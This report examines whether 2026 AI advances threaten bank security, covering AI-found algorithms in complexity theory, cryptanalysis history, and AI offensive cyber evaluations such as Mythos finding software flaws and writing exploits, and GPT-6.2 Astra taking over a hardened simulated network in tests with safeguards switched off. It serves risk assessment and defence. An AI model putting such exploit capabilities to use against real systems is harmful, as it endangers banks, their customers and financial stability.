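The first two came in a single paper. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n^3 steps for n points. In decades of trying, nobody had lowered either exponent. Theorists hypothesized that no algorithm could, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses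 with an algorithm that Claude had discovered, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The way Claude did it supports claim C. The main ingredients had been in print for more than 40 years. Claude started from a 1982 method of multiplying matrices and left out the operations that the answer didn't need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. They recall that many researchers had come to see the problem at the centre of their proof as one of the most reliably hard in the field, "and the evidence seemed good", which could also be said of factoring.

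The size of the improvement is much less alarming. The saving on 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008, where n is the length of the list. Ignoring constant factors, this halves the work only when the list has 2^1250 (about 10^376) numbers. If a new algorithm cut the exponent of the best attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve by the same proportion, the security level would fall from 128 bits to 127.95.

Some other gains were larger. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights a few of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One is a method for multiplying matrices in n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37. Another multiplies whole numbers in slightly under n log n steps, by lowering the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999.

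### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The third candidate was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe the refutation as perhaps the biggest bombshell of the year in their field. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches.

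Cleverer methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that any method's running time must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), where n is the number of switches and δ is some fixed number greater than zero. If δ were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the work, even for the best algorithm.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic followed the next day with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the work of an internal research version of Claude. Both algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which is more than the problem requires. Both run in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the O allows for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent grows with n but becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually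 drops below δn for any δ. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a puzzle with three switches to explain the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper. The puzzle has two rules, that switch 1 or 2 must be on and that switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both. Because both rules involve switch 2, one can't get this number by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying.

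The algorithm gets around this by adding a dial, T. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend of switches 2 and 3, in the proportions 1 − T and T. Setting T to 0 gives the original puzzle. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits in two. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. As T changes, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. Knowing that the line has height 3 at T = 1 and slope −2, one can follow it back to T = 0 and get the answer, 5.

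A large puzzle gives a curve instead of a line, and no position of the dial splits the puzzle completely. The algorithm therefore lets each part depend on a few summaries of the others, such as how many of their switches are on, and repeats the count for every combination of summaries. Smaller parts are quicker to count but need more summaries, and following the curve back to zero takes extra work. OpenAI's proof balances these demands so that, for large enough n, the total work is below any exponential.

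The proof needs n to be extraordinarily large. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, the exponent would be about 36% of n for a puzzle with 10^100 switches. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, the general bound would not beat trying every setting until the puzzle had about 10^126 switches. By comparison, the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version with the best bound, the input must have 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the technical names for switches and rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any smaller input, including every input that could fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries all the settings.

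*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reports that the algorithm has a lower threshold for some inputs. The calculations in the table measure slightly different things. Szeider finds where the algorithm's behaviour changes, Dias and Lima find where the proof begins to guarantee a saving over exhaustive search, and Majdoddin compares the algorithm with the best earlier ones.

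| Algorithm | No gain below about | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version with the best bound | 2^131,071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI, version in the main text | 2^(10^10) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, guaranteed saving when there are few clauses per variable | 2^(10^9) variables and clauses | Dias and Lima |
| Anthropic, as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses, improved to 2^420 | Majdoddin |
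| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, improved to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) | Majdoddin |

Majdoddin's work supports both sides. His improvements came in a paper dated 30 October, three days after Anthropic's, and Claude models did much of the work, so a first version can improve very quickly. But he also proved that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions of this kind can help with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, so going lower would take a new idea.

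A much better algorithm for 3-SAT might still be useless against encryption. An attacker can write the factoring of an RSA key as a 3-SAT formula, but for a 2,048-bit key the obvious formula has more than a million variables. An algorithm that solved formulas with n variables in 2^√n steps would be far faster than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has proved, but it would still need at least 2^1000 steps for this formula. Existing factoring methods need about 2^112. Those methods already take subexponential time, so RSA's security never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

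Theorists have also recovered much of what they lost, although a *WIRED* headline had called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker numbers, under an older hypothesis from 1990. The older hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(n^0.99), or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it.

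### Problems that turned out to be hard

In the same two months, AI also proved that some problems are hard. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof used a completely new construction, which she called "some alien craziness". Many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture.

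The VP≠VNP proofs followed in November. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n grid requires at least roughly 2^(log^(4/3) n) operations, and OpenAI's shows that it requires at least roughly 2^(log^(5/4) n). Both bounds are only slightly more than polynomial, while the best known method takes about 2^n operations.

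Neither result makes a bank's encryption safer. The Unique Games proof is about the hardest cases of a problem, but a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. VP≠VNP applies only to calculations built from addition and multiplication, and an attacker's computer can use other operations. Still, AI has been good at settling questions, and some of the answers have been that no shortcut exists. That is a problem for the view that AI will find one shortcut after another, and eventually one that breaks RSA.

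### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Anthropic's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis doesn't give attackers a way to factor RSA keys, even though the hypothesis is about primes and the keys are made from them. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the primes are distributed. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that about one in every 710 numbers near 2^1024 is prime, so there are more than 2^1013 primes with 1,024 bits. The Riemann hypothesis reduces the margin of error in counts like this. To factor a 2,048-bit key, an attacker has to find the two primes that its owner chose, and a more accurate count of the candidates doesn't help.

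An algorithm also runs at the same speed whether or not anyone has proved why it works. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so if its truth had led to a fast way of factoring, people could have used that method years ago without a proof. For the same reason, the six Google papers on the number field sieve did not change its speed. New techniques from the Riemann proof might one day help a codebreaker, but that would be a separate discovery.

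P versus NP is closer to cryptography, but it is a different question from whether RSA is safe. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm would exist, but it might be too slow to use.

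Most theorists believe that P does not equal NP, but RSA could be broken even if they are right. P≠NP means only that some problems in NP are hard, and nobody has shown that factoring is one of them. A problem can also be hard in the worst case but easy for most random keys. In Impagliazzo's scheme, a proof that P≠NP would rule out Algorithmica and leave the other four worlds open. A proof that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm would also prove P≠NP, which helps explain why nobody has found such a proof.

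The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not bring P=NP much closer either, because a subexponential algorithm need not be a polynomial one (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Aaronson lowered his confidence in P≠NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the VP≠VNP proofs.

### Proving theorems and finding attacks

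The main objection to claim C is that proving theorems is a different task from finding fast attacks. A mathematician can settle a conjecture by proving or refuting it, but a cryptanalyst, however intelligent, succeeds only if the cipher has a weakness. An attacker also can't ignore constant factors in an algorithm's running time, as theorists can. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a major result even though both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

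AI Frontiers replies that AI may do well at finding attacks because answers are easy to check, which is also why it has done well at mathematics and programming. An attack succeeds if it recovers the key. Labs train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when success is unambiguous. Full-strength ciphers are too hard to start with, but a lab can weaken them. A model that learns to attack AES with a few rounds can move on to a version with one more, and the next generation of models can start from there. The 3SUM result also suggests that the line between theorems and algorithms is less sharp than the objection implies, since Claude found an algorithm that experts had looked for and missed.

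This kind of training would probably work better on some ciphers than on others. Each round added to AES creates a new, harder problem for the model to train on. With RSA, known methods already factor small keys, so a model could earn its reward without discovering anything. The lab would have to reward it for beating those methods, then hope that an advantage on small keys carried over to 2,048-bit keys. Even a model that became better at searching might find no attack, because there may be none to find. If a lab tried this for a year and failed, the result would be some of the best evidence yet that RSA is safe, but the lab would have little reason to publish it.

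## The view that deployed encryption remains safe

The cryptographers who urged calm in late November and December 2026 argue that an attack on paper is usually a long way from one that could take money out of a bank, though few of them thought AI would stop finding attacks. They say that nobody has shown an attack on a deployed cipher at the key sizes now recommended, and that the best known attacks would have to improve enormously before anyone could run them. They add that ciphers usually weaken in public, over years, which leaves time to replace them, but the historical record only partly supports this last argument.

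### What the experts argued

Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that, on today's evidence, the mathematical foundations of the digital world are not starting to crumble. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on those foundations. She thinks a cipher earns trust by withstanding determined attempts to break it, so if an AI model's determined attack fails, people should trust the cipher more.

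Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, applies similar reasoning to lattices. He takes some comfort from Anthropic's theoretical attack, because it suggests that the labs have been examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best attack they could find. But outsiders can draw that conclusion only if they know what the labs tried. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) therefore urges AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each one. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes CIRG as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

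Much of the reassurance concerned only the lattice result. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA remained unbroken even by cryptographers' infamously low bar for calling a standard broken. He was writing on 1 December, the day before US agencies revealed that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the standard built on it. She concludes that "we are largely fine", but her article assesses only the lattice result, even though it appeared on 3 December, after the agencies' announcement.

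Experts who did address the undisclosed discoveries were more guarded. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton says the weaknesses are theoretical and cost too much to exploit, though he also calls this "a watershed moment". Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London lists three possible explanations for the warnings: a new attack on RSA or elliptic curves, a more efficient quantum attack on them, or better error correction for quantum computers. He says no public evidence favours any of these. If he is right, Sassone's description of the weaknesses is a reasonable guess at best.

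Schneier thought the NSA's guidance implied a weakness in elliptic curves, but "almost certainly not a break that exposes operational systems". British officials may be better placed to judge. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report in The Register that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use and saw "no immediate threat". Their statement is reassuring but not conclusive, because officials also have reasons to prevent a panic.

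Two of the least alarmed commentators have commercial interests in the debate. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Most such products rely on structured lattices, so her company would gain from confidence in them. Ben-Sasson runs StarkWare, whose technology relies on hash functions, so his company would gain from doubts about lattices. He recommends hash-based methods because he considers them less patterned than lattices and therefore more resistant to AI. Despite these opposing interests, both say that the lattice attack poses no immediate threat.

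### How large the margins are

AES has the clearest safety margin. The attack that AI improved in July works only on a seven-round version of AES, which no bank uses. It needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Even if a bank encrypted a trillion blocks of the attacker's choice every second, collecting that many would take more than a trillion years.

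For public-key methods, the margin is how many times faster an attack would have to become to break them. Reducing a 256-bit elliptic curve from 128 bits of security to 80, a breakable level, would require an attack about 280 trillion times faster than the best published one. Reducing 2,048-bit RSA from 112 bits to 80 would require an attack about four billion times faster.

Security margins nearly this large have disappeared before. Defeating MD5, a once-standard method of computing fingerprints of data, should have taken about 2^64 steps. By 2013 researchers had reduced this to about 2^18, a loss of 46 bits of security. The elliptic curve in the example would need to lose 48 bits.

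A longer key restores some of the margin if the attack remains exponential. According to Valsorda, the NSA's advisory allows P-384 (a larger elliptic curve) and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps where post-quantum signatures aren't yet available. If he is right that the undisclosed discovery affects 256-bit curves, and if the attack's running time grows as the cube of the key length, P-384 would be only about 3.4 times harder to break than P-256, which would make it a poor stopgap. The NSA's choice therefore suggests an attack that reduces the margin without eliminating it. This is weak evidence, though, because the agency's older rules already excluded P-256.

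### Three slow failures

DES, the US encryption standard adopted in 1977, failed because its key was too short. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in about a day. Researchers later found cleverer attacks, but these required trillions of messages encrypted under the same key, so trying every possible key remained the practical danger. Volunteers sharing the work over the internet found a key this way in 1997, and a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation did so in 1998. AES became the standard in 2001, and NIST withdrew DES in 2005.

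MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions. Signing a long document directly would be slow, so the signer signs its hash instead. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. An attacker who found a collision could get a harmless file signed, then attach the signature to the other file.

Ron Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner workings, using starting values that the real function doesn't allow, and recommended switching to another function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the full function in 2004. In December 2008 another team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 hash. A commercial certificate authority signed one, which was for an ordinary website, and the team copied the signature to the other, which made its holder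 a certificate authority too. The team could then have impersonated any secure website, including a bank's.

SHA-1 lasted longer. A collision should have taken about 2^80 steps, but in February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed 2^69. Nobody produced a collision until February 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, made two different PDF files with the same hash. The work took about 2^63 steps, or roughly 6,500 years of computing on a single processor plus 110 years on a graphics chip. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only the month before.

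| Method | Early public warning | Demonstrated attack | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997 | 20 years |
| MD5 | 1996 | 2004 (collision), 2008 (forged certificate) | 8 and 12 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years |

The warnings did come years ahead, as people who hold the calm view expect, but the time was used badly. In 2008, the authority that signed the certificate still relied on MD5, twelve years after Dobbertin's warning and four years after real collisions became public. Cash machines also still use Triple DES.

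The public record is also incomplete. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, revealed that his team had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers. IBM had kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and academics did not discover it until around 1990. In 2012 investigators found that the makers of the spyware Flame had forged a Microsoft signature using a variant of the MD5 collision attack that no academic had published. Soghoian notes that the last US codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country.

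### SIKE

SIKE failed in 2022 with almost no warning. It relied on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each side started from the same public curve, followed a secret sequence of isogenies and published the final curve. An eavesdropper would have to work out the sequence from the first and last curves, which nobody knew how to do quickly.

To combine their routes into a shared secret, the two sides also had to publish where certain points on the first curve had landed. These extra points were SIKE's weakness. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover the route from them, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Their program broke the smallest recommended key in about an hour on one processor core and the largest in less than a day, and longer keys would not have fixed the weakness.

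NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022, and Castryck and Decru posted their attack on 30 July. The underlying design was eleven years old. The one earlier sign of weakness came in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the same kind of extra information to attack variants of the design, but his method did not work on the version that became SIKE.

In February of that year, Ward Beullens had also shown that a laptop could recover a key for Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, in about 53 hours. Rainbow was one of NIST's three finalists for signatures. Beullens had published a weaker attack on it sixteen months earlier, so specialists had some notice, though far less than with SHA-1.

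*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reasonably treats SIKE as a success for public review, because the flaw came to light before anyone depended on the scheme. But the same competition produced ML-KEM, which, according to Martin, now helps protect about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare. A sudden failure of ML-KEM would affect a system in daily use, although today's computers could not read the traffic unless the older algorithm that usually runs alongside it also failed.

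### What makes a failure sudden

Age and scrutiny make a failure less likely, but they don't guarantee that it will be gradual. Mathematicians had spent decades on discrete-logarithm problems in number systems called fields of small characteristic before those problems became easy in 2013. A method's structure is a better guide to how fast it will fail. DES, MD5 and SHA-1 mix data over many rounds, and attackers usually make progress on such designs a few rounds or a few bits at a time. SIKE hid one secret behind a single mathematical relation, and one idea was enough to expose it.

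| Method | Public since | What an attacker could exploit | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1998 | Little beyond regularities in its ten rounds | Gradual |
| RSA | 1977 | The key is a product of two primes | Gradual so far, but one new idea could end that |
| Elliptic curves | 1985 | The rule for adding points | Sudden |
| Structured lattices | 1996; 2010s for the kind in ML-KEM | Repeating patterns in the grid | Hard to predict from so short a record |

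AES has the strongest case for remaining safe because it has so little structure to exploit. RSA is older and has mostly weakened gradually. Factoring methods improved in public from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and users responded with longer keys. But RSA's security still depends on a single problem, the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

Elliptic curves look stronger than RSA by the usual measure but may be more brittle. The best published attack on a well-chosen curve is essentially a method from 1978 that works on almost any system of this type and doesn't use the curve's special properties. An attack that did use them could be far faster from the start, as has happened with badly chosen curves. In the late 1990s, several researchers independently found that discrete logarithms on one family, called anomalous curves, take hardly any longer to find than to check. The standards now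 exclude those curves.

The NSA's advice to adopt structured lattices surprised Schneier because they are the newest of the four. He argued that less-studied algorithms should be more vulnerable to AI, and Anthropic's attack does exploit the lattices' structure. Ben-Sasson's hash-based alternative would avoid that structure for signatures, but it can't replace ML-KEM for key agreement.

### If AI shortens the warning

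The obvious objection to the record is that it reflects how fast people work. Twelve years passed between the first attack on SHA-1 and the first collision, and AI might do the same work in weeks. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* estimates that a publishable result in cryptanalysis now costs about $100,000 and takes a model a week. Between 17 and 28 July 2026, three separate AI-assisted efforts produced attacks on three families of ciphers. The article's author had written in 2025 that AI attacks software and people, "never the math", but withdrew that claim after the July results.

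One of those results was an attack on LEA, an internationally standardised 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds had needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic's model found one that needed fewer than 2^30 messages and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but an engineer watching for gradual progress on those 13 rounds would have seen none before an attack became practical. The article concludes that the greatest danger is to little-known ciphers that seemed safe mainly because nobody had tried to attack them. Banks that use AES everywhere are in a better position than those with proprietary ciphers in old equipment.

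AI shortens some parts of the delay more than others. Between 2005 and 2017, cryptanalysts cut the SHA-1 attack from 2^69 steps to 2^63, a factor of 64. The rest of the wait was for faster hardware and someone willing to pay for the computation. An AI that had found the final version of the attack in 2005 would have saved years of research, but somebody would still have had to perform 2^63 steps on the computers of the time. A government might have managed that, but very few criminals could have.

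Large security margins therefore remain valuable even if AI speeds up research. Goldwasser wants designers to choose key sizes that allow for AI's future progress, and CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. This is a strong defence for AES but a weaker one for elliptic curves and lattices, where a single discovery might remove most of the margin, so CIRG also recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics.

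The assumption that there will be time to react is weaker. Replacing a bank's encryption takes years, and AI has sped up the search for attacks much more than it has sped up that work. The public may not hear about the first step toward an attack, because AI companies now report some discoveries privately to governments. Mowshowitz rejects the word "cracked" but still concludes that current systems "will remain secure for less time than we expected".

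That is a reason to start replacing vulnerable methods now, but carefully. Soghoian warns of an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change could itself take down important systems, and he cites the recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption that network changes can cause.

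## The view that attackers will go around the encryption

Claim D, that AI will breach banks without breaking encryption, doesn't depend on new mathematics. In February 2016 hackers got into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to Swift to request nearly $1 billion from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed held up most of the requests but paid out $101 million. The messages had passed Swift's authentication, so a stronger cipher would not have helped.

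That theft took a skilled team and months of preparation. Financial authorities fear that AI will make such break-ins easier and faster. They also fear that one flaw could let attackers into many banks at once, because banks share software and suppliers.

### Why banks could fail together

Each stage of an attack on a network produces error messages, logs or code that an AI model can read, so the model can quickly tell whether that stage worked and try something else if it didn't. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, argue that this makes hacking unusually well suited to AI. They estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In July that cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on several other frontier models, and as little as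 $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. These prices are for an attempt, which may fail. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are the only models that the bulletin reports fully taking over a simulated network.

Defenders can use the same models, but Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. AI that makes flaws easier to find could therefore help attackers more, even if both sides adopt it equally fast. Banks also have too little incentive to look for flaws in software they share, because a bank that finds one pays for the whole search while every other user of the software benefits too.

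The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) concentrates on what it calls correlated failures. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If every breach comes from an unrelated flaw in one bank's own software, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in 13 million. If all 100 banks run the same program, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use it against every bank, there is a 1% chance that they are all breached together. A central bank would worry only about the second case, even though both average one breach a year.

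The IMF says the damage could then spread through lost confidence, interrupted payments, shortages of cash and fire sales. A bank that can't send payments leaves other banks without money they were counting on. Those banks may have to borrow or sell assets in a hurry, and the sales push down prices for everyone who holds the same assets. Depositors may also withdraw money from banks that haven't been attacked. Heavy enough losses could raise doubts about whether some institutions are solvent. According to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*, the IMF also warned that reliance on a few platforms and cloud providers could make any single weakness more damaging.

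Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, took the argument to the G20 group of large economies in August. His central point in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) is that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the whole market. He links this danger especially to the financial system's "highly concentrated third-party service providers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. An attacker who got into one of these suppliers might not need to attack the banks separately.

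Bailey asked firms to prepare for several of them going down at once. According to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*, he asked that they be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software on them. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* compares this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on a financial system's hard drives. Recovery could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money. The register describes this scenario to help the government plan and does not predict that it will happen.

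### What Mythos found

Most of the authorities' concern stems from Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, also included open-source developers.

Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* gives the results for open-source code, which anyone can read and banks use alongside their own programs. Techzine's *Anthropic’s Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* also reports how many of the serious flaws developers had heard about and fixed by then.

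| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Mythos rated high or critical in severity | 6,202 |
| Human experts checked, from those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Experts found to be real | 1,587 |
| Experts confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to developers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They found that about nine in ten of the reports they checked were real, a high rate for an automated search, though Mythos had rated many of them as more severe than they were. Anthropic projected from these results that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is reasonable if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones, but too high if the reviewers started with the most promising.

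Developers had patched 14% of the serious flaws disclosed to them. Techzine reports that each fix took two weeks on average and that some open-source developers had asked Anthropic to slow down. This supports the IMF's argument that attackers can find and use flaws faster than defenders can fix them, if attackers have a comparable model.

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was something "fishy" about the low number of patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Some secrecy is normal because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but it also means outsiders can't yet judge how many of the flaws would be useful in a real attack.

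A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, a way of turning it into unauthorised access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills. The research group collected about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits. This is the more worrying skill for banks, because writing a reliable exploit used to take scarce expertise.

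Aldasoro and colleagues report that about seven critical vulnerabilities a day were published in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Mythos was announced. They caution that the number of vulnerabilities published also depends on how much software exists and how many people are looking for flaws in it. A rise can be good news if it means that defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do.

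### The hardest simulated network

Finding flaws in a program is easier than taking over a company's network, where an attacker has to get from one computer to another and recover from mistakes. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks without human help.

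The institute then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the April network, Zero Energy had no weak route that the testers had planted for a model to find, and its builders followed many standard defensive practices.

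Three OpenAI models attempted Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two of them had succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

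The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not previously seen models do in these tests. Their attacks cost far less than the $5,000 to $10,000 that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July for an attack with Mythos. The two estimates come from different methods and networks, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how fast the cost is falling, but the cheaper attack was on the harder network.

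Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and a configuration mistake let the models start with more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no login details, but their position was roughly that of an attacker already inside the network. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users.

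The head start doesn't matter much for judging the danger to banks, because real attackers often get a first foothold with a stolen password or a deceptive email. It matters more that Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders. A large bank has staff watching day and night, and they might notice a 15-hour attack and cut off the attacker's access. The test could not measure whether either model would have escaped detection. It did show that a model can compromise a hardened network without human help, and the institute considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

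GPT-6 Astra did less well on real products than on Zero Energy, which it had beaten every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

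OpenAI gives only approved security users the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking, but criminals may soon have something similar. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks, down from six to ten. Safeguards on downloadable models are easy to bypass because no company controls access. If that lag held, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. The Institute warns, however, that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability, which began with Mythos.

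### Flaws in encryption software

Some of the flaws AI has found are in software that performs encryption, as Heartbleed was. The code skips a necessary check or leaks the key, although the cipher itself is sound. Mythos's work on the mathematics of the ciphers is a separate matter.

Mythos found a missing check in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. It wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker create a fake bank website that customers could not tell from the real one, according to Techzine. When wolfSSL checked the signature on a bank's certificate, it did not always reject hashes that were too short to be secure, which made forgery much easier. The elliptic-curve mathematics behind the signature was sound, and wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the code.

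To a customer on the fake site, the attack would have looked just like a break of elliptic-curve cryptography. The bank could have done little about it, because the flaw was in software on the customer's device. Many devices that use wolfSSL are small embedded ones, which often get updates late or not at all, so some may stay vulnerable even after the developers release a fix.

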